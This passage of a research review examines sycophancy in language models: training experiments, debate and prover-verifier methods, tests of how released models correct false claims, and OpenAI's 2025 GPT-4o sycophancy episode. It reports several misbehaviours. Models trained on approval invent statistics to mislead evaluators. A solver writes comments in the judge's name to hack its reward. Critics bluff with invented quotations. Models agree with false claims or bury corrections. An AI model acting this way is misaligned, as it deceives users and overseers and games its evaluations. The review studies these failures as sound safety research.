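The earliest results come from Sharma and colleagues, who tracked three forms of sycophancy in 2023 Claude models while a reward model shaped the answers. A model could praise a text more because the user liked it (feedback sycophancy), change a factual answer to fit the user's guess (answer sycophancy), or repeat the user's mistake, such as discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name (mimicry).

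Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, mimicry and answer sycophancy fell. Differences in the starting model, the requests or the optimisation method could explain why mimicry rose in one test and fell in the other. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not its only source. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away.

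They also had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers to each misconception, all from a model instructed to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picked answers were still sycophantic. With a judge that always preferred truthful answers, about 25% would have been, and in those cases none of the 4,096 answers must have been truthful. So when there was at least one truthful answer, the reward model picked one only about a third of the time.

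This was a hard test, because the truthful answers were slips by a model trying to mislead, and a carefully explained correction might have scored higher. Selection also made the answers more truthful on average across all the misconceptions. It worked better still when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores indicated.

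### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings makes models better at fooling people. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

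The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on the choices of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (r = 0.63).

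People then checked answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written each answer before or after training. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

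| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the first set-up, readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

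The first two columns of figures also show which answers gained approval. People gave a wrong verdict when they approved a wrong answer or rejected a right one. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in approved wrong answers is half the sum of the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts. The change in approved right answers is half of what remains when the change in wrong verdicts is subtracted from the change in approval. As a share of all answers, approved wrong answers rose by about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three set-ups, while approved right answers changed by about −5, +1 and 0. Training on approval therefore made wrong answers more convincing without any clear gain for right ones.

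In the reading task, the models invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The evaluators did not become careless, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

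The time limit made the reading task especially hard. A passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) has roughly 3,800 words, and the students in the eye-tracking experiment on corrections would have needed about 18 minutes to read it. In three minutes, an evaluator could check a quotation or two but mostly had to trust the argument. A rater who reads an unfamiliar explanation of the sun's colour without access to other sources is in a similar position.

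But the evaluators had no earlier belief about these passages, so the experiment doesn't show what training would do if they had. A shared misconception could make the problem worse, because a model that defends it only has to confirm what raters already think. Larger models also have more knowledge, and may earn approval with right answers more easily than these models did.

### When only correct answers earn a reward

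In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report an experiment in which the reward depended only on correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, whatever argument it gave, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People checked the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness now improved in both tasks, so the original models had room to do better. People also accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on approval. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, people often found the explanations unconvincing and marked that they were unsure. In the programming task, they became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct.

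The difference probably arises because an evaluator can test a program by running it, even without understanding it, so a more correct program tends to earn more approval. An answer about a passage needs an argument to support it, and nothing in this training rewarded good arguments. The model learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain why it was right.

Surprising truths are much more like the reading task. An assistant trained only to be correct might tell a user that the sun is white from space, with an explanation that convinces nobody. Later training on ratings could undo the gain in truthfulness. Training on approval, by contrast, makes arguments more persuasive whether or not their conclusions are correct. A reward for justifying surprising truths would have to depend on both correctness and persuasiveness.

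### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on school mathematics problems for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as training continued.

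The researchers then trained two models in alternating rounds. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger prover, trained with about a thousand times as much computing power in the main experiment, wrote the solutions. Half the time, the prover had a helpful role, which was to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. The other half, it had a "sneaky" role, which was to get wrong solutions accepted. In each new round, the verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones written to fool it.

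The prover's reward depended on how convincing the verifier found a solution compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. If V is the solution's score minus the average, the most successful version of the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

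A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct. A correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average gets −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. The more convincing a wrong solution is, the larger its penalty. A model succeeds under this reward only if its solution is both correct and convincing.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, people could check them about as well as the solutions the model wrote before training, which were in the style of human derivations. But the helpful solutions were still less accurate than those from the model trained for correctness alone. People also caught fewer errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

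The researchers also tested what happens when a prover is rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Against verifiers from early rounds, such a prover could end up with fewer than 20% of its answers correct. Larger verifiers and those from later rounds took longer to fool. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that the judge's ability limits how well a reward for persuasion works.

People got better at checking solutions, even though the prover trained only against a small AI verifier. This suggests that developers could train a model to explain corrections clearly without asking people to rate every answer. But the method needs questions with known answers. Settled misconceptions, such as those about the sun's colour, could provide them. The verifier would also have to tend to reject the same true answers that people doubt. If it already rated "sunlight is white" as true, it would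 accept a poor explanation, and the prover would learn little about persuading someone who doesn't know this.

Making the steps clearer may also help less in a correction than in mathematics. Readers can check each step of a school math problem with a little arithmetic, but an explanation of scattered sunlight rests on facts that most of them have to take on trust.

### Training with a critic

Debate training gives the judge an opponent's criticism instead of training a better judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge replaces human raters, and reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which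 did not change during training.

In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the vote and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither version used the true answer to calculate rewards.

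Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy first improved and then fell. The solver learned to write comments in the judge's name, such as one saying the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
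| AI judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who can't measure accuracy, as is common outside mathematics, wouldn't know when to stop training the version without a critic. The figures come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point advantage.

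Training did not teach the critic to be honest, because its reward grew only when the solver lost. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer criticism. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but the researchers note that they can also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. A surprising truth often takes longer to explain than the misconception it replaces, so a strict limit could favour the misconception.

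When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the judge and kept accuracy higher, although the solver's replies included accusations and text in capital letters as well as mathematics.

Besides *debate with a critic*, they tried showing the judge two separate solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, much like the comparisons in ordinary RLHF. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. A second answer may help little unless it includes a criticism of the first. An explained correction challenges the misconception, but it can't address the particular arguments in the agreeing answer beside it.

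The most relevant result for misconceptions comes from a smaller experiment in which Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train only the critic, keeping the solver fixed. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or refuting it, and it improved only slowly.

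The model could therefore learn to recognise the truth more easily than it could learn to convince the judge of it. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from, but they did not test which. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so a critic sometimes had to argue against the judge's own wrong answer. This is a little like correcting a rater's misconception, except that the judge's mistakes were errors in particular calculations, not widely shared beliefs.

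Other work on debate training has had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics in 2026 and found that solutions became more accurate while critics learned to fool the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, which the model and the judge could handle well before training. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy on reading questions. Kenton and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

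In mathematics, correct solutions were often the easiest way to earn votes, so when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. A solver might not learn to answer correctly when most judges share a misconception.

Skill at persuasion may also carry over to new problems better than skill at solving them. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, problem-solving skill carried over much less well, but skill at persuading the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If that holds outside mathematics, a model could learn to exploit raters on other subjects and then use the same methods when it responds to misconceptions.

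### Rewards for support and warmth

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is more relevant to misconceptions, because they tested their models on messages from users who made invalid or doubtful claims. They wanted to find out whether rewarding a model for being kind or supportive teaches it to agree when it shouldn't, and they used an AI judge instead of human raters.

The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote marking instructions for each value without being told about sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with instructions that emphasised the value and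 another with instructions that favoured its opposite.

After 1,000 training steps, the models that had learned from the emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of answers, and their counterparts in 36.93%. This 2.95-point gap is a difference between two kinds of training, not a rise during training. Models trained with neutral instructions scored 37.89%, so the emphasised values added only about two points. But models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap was also still growing, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

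Because the researchers selected the values to produce the effect, the average is weak evidence of how often developers cause it by accident. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment does show that a developer can unintentionally penalise corrections just by asking a judge to reward supportive answers.

It doesn't show whether the models that agreed less had learned to explain. To find out, researchers would need to count explained corrections, unexplained corrections, hedged answers and agreement before and after training on ratings. The closest measure in these experiments is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale of agreement, but it doesn't capture whether a challenge comes with reasons. On that scale, the two kinds of training differed by an average of only 0.17 out of 6, which could reflect slightly softer corrections, more hedging or more agreement.

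Training examples can have a similar effect to rewards. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic. The instructions for making the training answers warmer were to express empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. A model can evidently become less willing to correct people even when the training is meant to change only its tone.

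## Tests of released models: how they correct users' false claims

Unlike those training experiments, tests of released models show the replies users get after every stage of training, with any instructions the developer has added. In recent tests, these models often told users that a claim was wrong, but many of the corrections were indirect or took up two or three lines of a long reply, and many readers didn't conclude that the claim was false.

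### Checking a claim and helping with it

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers took 179 multiple-choice questions from a test of academic knowledge and filled in each question's three wrong answers in turn, which gave 537 false statements per language and 2,685 in total. For example, they could make a false statement from a question about how often the number of sunspots rises sharply by filling in "one hundred years" instead of eleven.

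The models received each statement in three kinds of request. The first asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to it. In the third, a professor asked for academic papers. The student and the professor sometimes named a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research. Their requests resemble ordinary use, because people who hold a misconception rarely ask an assistant to check it.

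The researchers then searched the replies for four types of phrase. The first two in the table count as pushback and the other two as affirmation.

| Type of phrase | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

Most models pushed back less often when someone asked for help than when asked whether the statement was true. So a model could call a statement false in one conversation and recommend reading about it in the next, without mentioning the error. The gap was small for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. All seven models pushed back less when the statement supposedly came from a textbook than when it came from a friend. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes a similar result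 from 2024, in which models agreed with false health claims more often when the question took the claim more firmly for granted.

Models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to requests for help. They mixed pushback with affirmation in 29.4% of replies, or 45% of those with any pushback. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most, in 60.1% of its replies. Most models usually put the affirmation first, so a student might read that a statement was insightful before learning that it was wrong. Explicit refutation was also rarer in replies to requests for help, and in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly.

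These figures don't directly measure how often models hedge. The researchers counted "the accurate answer is actually..." as indirect pushback, although it plainly tells the user that the claim is wrong. They also ignored facts that contradicted the statement unless the model framed them as a correction. A list of search terms that included "eleven-year solar cycle" could therefore count as no pushback, though an attentive student would notice the conflict. Part of the gap between checking and helping may therefore be a difference in how models present the facts.

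A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the phrases. The researchers compared its labels with those of two native speakers per language, scoring agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The model's average scores were between 0.67 and 0.78, but only 0.55 to 0.69 for indirect pushback, the type that matters most for hedging. The native speakers agreed with each other more closely, at 0.80 or above, but in languages other than English they started from the same suggested labels, which probably raised their agreement.

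The researchers considered labelling explanations of why a statement was wrong, but the material was too technical for them to label reliably. The study therefore can't distinguish bare corrections from explained ones. The statements also differ from misconceptions, because they are wrong answers to exam questions and perhaps few people believe them.

### What readers took from the replies

The same researchers showed real replies to 300 online workers, 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese. They told participants that the task was to pick the best search terms from each reply, which kept their attention away from the corrections, much as a student's own purpose would. Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a reply to each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of reply, and all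 four groups saw the same statements.

| Kind of reply | Belief among English and German speakers | Belief among Chinese speakers | Ratings of "inaccurate" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation, no affirmation | Clear fall | No clear fall | English 46.7%, German 43.8% |
| Indirect pushback, no affirmation | No clear fall | No clear fall | English 28.7%, German 28.6% |
| Affirmation, then indirect pushback | No clear fall | Clear fall | Not reported |
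| Affirmation only | No clear fall | No clear fall | Not reported |

The last column shows the share of ratings in which people called the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the reply. Even after explicit refutation, more than half of the ratings were neutral or favourable to the statement. The replies were long and technical. Across all replies to requests for help, the average length was 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. Someone looking for search terms could easily skip those lines. In the experiments where corrections changed beliefs most, the correction was nearly all that people had to read.

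The shares don't show how many people changed their minds, because the paper doesn't give the shares from before the replies. Comparing the groups is more informative. The share of "inaccurate" ratings was 18 points higher after explicit refutation than after indirect pushback among English speakers, and 15 points higher among German speakers. With roughly 125 ratings in each group, each difference has a standard error of about 6 points, and somewhat more in practice because each person gave five ratings. The advantage is probably real, since the results in the two languages are close.

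Directness may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose explicit replies that contained several refuting phrases, while the indirect replies had at most two lines of pushback. People may have noticed the explicit refutations because there were more of them. After reading several replies that called a statement false, they may also have guessed that the remaining statements were false.

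Chinese speakers showed a clear change only when a reply affirmed the statement before pushing back indirectly. They may be more used to reading disagreement into polite wording, but that would not explain why explicit refutation failed, or why indirect pushback worked only after affirmation. Each group had about 25 people and saw five replies, and the researchers chose different statements and replies for each language. The Chinese-speaking participants were also better educated on average. A few unusually clear or unclear replies could have produced the whole difference, so the result is poor evidence that Chinese speakers need softer corrections.

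Participants also rated how clear and helpful each reply was. These ratings could show whether people mark a reply down for telling them plainly that a statement is false, which is what matters for training on ratings. But the researchers collected them mainly to disguise the purpose of the study, and the paper doesn't report them.

### Making a model stop and check

The two Qwen models pushed back often, and the researchers noticed a possible reason in the text these models write while working out a reply. More than 95% of these texts contained the word "wait", usually before the model checked the user's statement. The share was 17.6% for Mistral Small 4, 5.9% for Gemma 4 and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

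The researchers therefore tried a remedy that Cheng and colleagues had proposed, which was to put "Wait a minute" at the start of the reply and let the model continue. A language model writes by continuing the text so far, so the first words of a reply influence the rest. They tested the phrase in English and in the user's language, on 500 requests for help per model and language.

Both versions could make models push back more against false statements. In English, some models then pushed back as often as they did when users asked directly whether a statement was true. The phrase contains no facts, so these models must already have been able to recognise many of the errors. The remedy also reduced praise and indirect wording, but didn't always remove them.

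Some of the increases came with more false positives, meaning pushback against true statements. This can outweigh the benefit when users are usually right. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 statements are true. If the remedy raises pushback from 65% to 85% of false statements and from 2% to 5% of true ones, the model corrects 20 more errors but wrongly challenges 27 more true statements. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) likewise reports that weak checking of users' assumptions makes models worse at answering questions in general.

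The remedy addresses how often and how directly a model objects. The researchers didn't show the altered replies to participants, so it is unknown whether those replies would change more minds.

### False premises in system cards and audits

Some developers test how well their models correct false claims and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of false premises as one of its measures of honesty. According to a summary of the card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model rejected 80.0% of the false premises, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A news report, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), gives 77.2% for Opus 4.7.

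The scores can't be compared with the 65.3% in *Pushback in a Haystack* because the questions and scoring differ. A single percentage also doesn't show how a model corrects people. Two models could both score 80% even if one explained each error and the other only mentioned that there was one.

A model can also overcorrect in tone. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A developer that tracked only agreement would have missed that increase.

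Independent tests show that models can differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on the user's own device. Given 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist, the model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of them. Based on the gaps the paper reports, the rates for three comparable small models were about 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The audited model refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions that it should have answered.

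Small size alone can't explain such a high rate, since the other models were small too. But inventing facts about something that doesn't exist is a different failure from agreeing with a popular myth. The model may lack the information to tell that the thing is imaginary, whereas most models were trained on many refutations of common misconceptions.

### When the model knows who is asking

Many assistants now keep notes about their users and add the notes to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this makes models agree when they shouldn't. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each containing a doubtful or false claim that suited the person. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without information about the sender.

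The main measure was again inappropriate agreement, which includes some hedged answers. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply describes the science as complex and still debated. The reply doesn't endorse the claim, but the researchers class it as sycophantic because it presents a settled question as open.

A one-paragraph profile of the sender, placed directly before the message, had the largest effect:

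| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The sender's profile | +6.97 |
| The sender's profile, then a long conversation by the same person | +3.53 |
| The sender's profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

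Without added information, models agreed inappropriately in roughly 22% of replies on average, so the profile raised the rate by about a third. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without the profile, rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. A user's chance of getting a correction therefore depends far more on which model they use than on whether it has their profile.

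Someone else's profile made little difference, so models weren't just reacting to extra text about a person. A matching profile may show a model what the user would like to hear. It may also make the claim seem more reasonable, since the researchers wrote the messages to fit the profiles. Personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different person, which suggests a chatty, personal context has some effect of its own.

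The sender's attitude made a larger difference than the profile. Without any personal information, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose senders seemed closed to criticism and 14.0% of those whose senders seemed open to it. The effect of adding a profile was almost the same whether a mistake could cause a high level of harm (6.99 points) or a medium one (6.94 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and think it probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. Their invented people expressed their preferences more clearly and consistently than real users do, and an assistant's real notes may be irrelevant to the question. An AI model also graded the replies, including some it had written.

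### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Within two days, the company could see that the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

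OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

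User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

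Afterwards the company promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let some users try new models early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release even when user trials looked good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of such data risky because people don't yet understand all the ways it can go wrong.

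OpenAI had access to the training records, so its account deserves some weight. But it called the explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The case also doesn't show that ratings in general produce sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what made up its main reward signal, and human preferences may have been part of the signal that was limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up also differs from a rater's choice because the user sees one answer and often has a personal stake in it.

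The reported behaviour was also quite different from agreeing with a myth. OpenAI describes flattery, support for users' doubts and anger, and encouragement of impulsive actions. It does not report in either post whether the model corrected fewer factual errors or hedged more.

### Where hedging could come from

We would expect models to hedge if ratings taught them to avoid correcting people. A model that praises a statement and then calls it an oversimplification gives both believers and doubters something to like. If many raters read as quickly as the people looking for search terms, they may also miss the correction, so it may barely lower the answer's score. Models are also less likely to challenge people who seem closed to criticism, and in preference data such people favour agreement more strongly than others do.

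Models could also learn the same behaviour from their training text, before anyone rates their answers. Teachers, colleagues and reviewers often soften their criticism, and few people would bluntly tell professors that their research is wrong. A model that imitates them will hedge without being rewarded for it. The results for different languages partly fit this explanation, because *Pushback in a Haystack* associates Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba with more indirect communication. But five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, although earlier research describes praise as more restrained in South Asian cultures. Models may also know less in some languages, and a model that isn't sure of a fact has good reason to hedge.

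Instructions can have a similar effect. The student in the experiment asked for search terms, so a model that supplied them and kept its objection brief was following the request. Developers also give their models standing instructions that users don't see. OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm from the GPT-4o update by changing these instructions before it replaced the model. Someone who saw only the answers before and after the change could have mistaken it for new training.

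The large differences between models show that frequent hedging and agreement are avoidable, but they don't show what causes them. Developers use different training texts, rewards and instructions, and they rarely publish enough detail for anyone to separate the effects. Training experiments give more direct evidence about causes because researchers can change the reward and keep the rest the same. Those experiments lack a count of refutations and hedges, but researchers could use the phrase labels to make one if a developer released versions of a model from before and after training on ratings.

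Whatever its cause, hedging can leave users misinformed. Indirect pushback without affirmation did not clearly lower belief in any of the three language groups. In the experiment on financial misconceptions, a neutral discussion left some people more entrenched than an unrelated task did.
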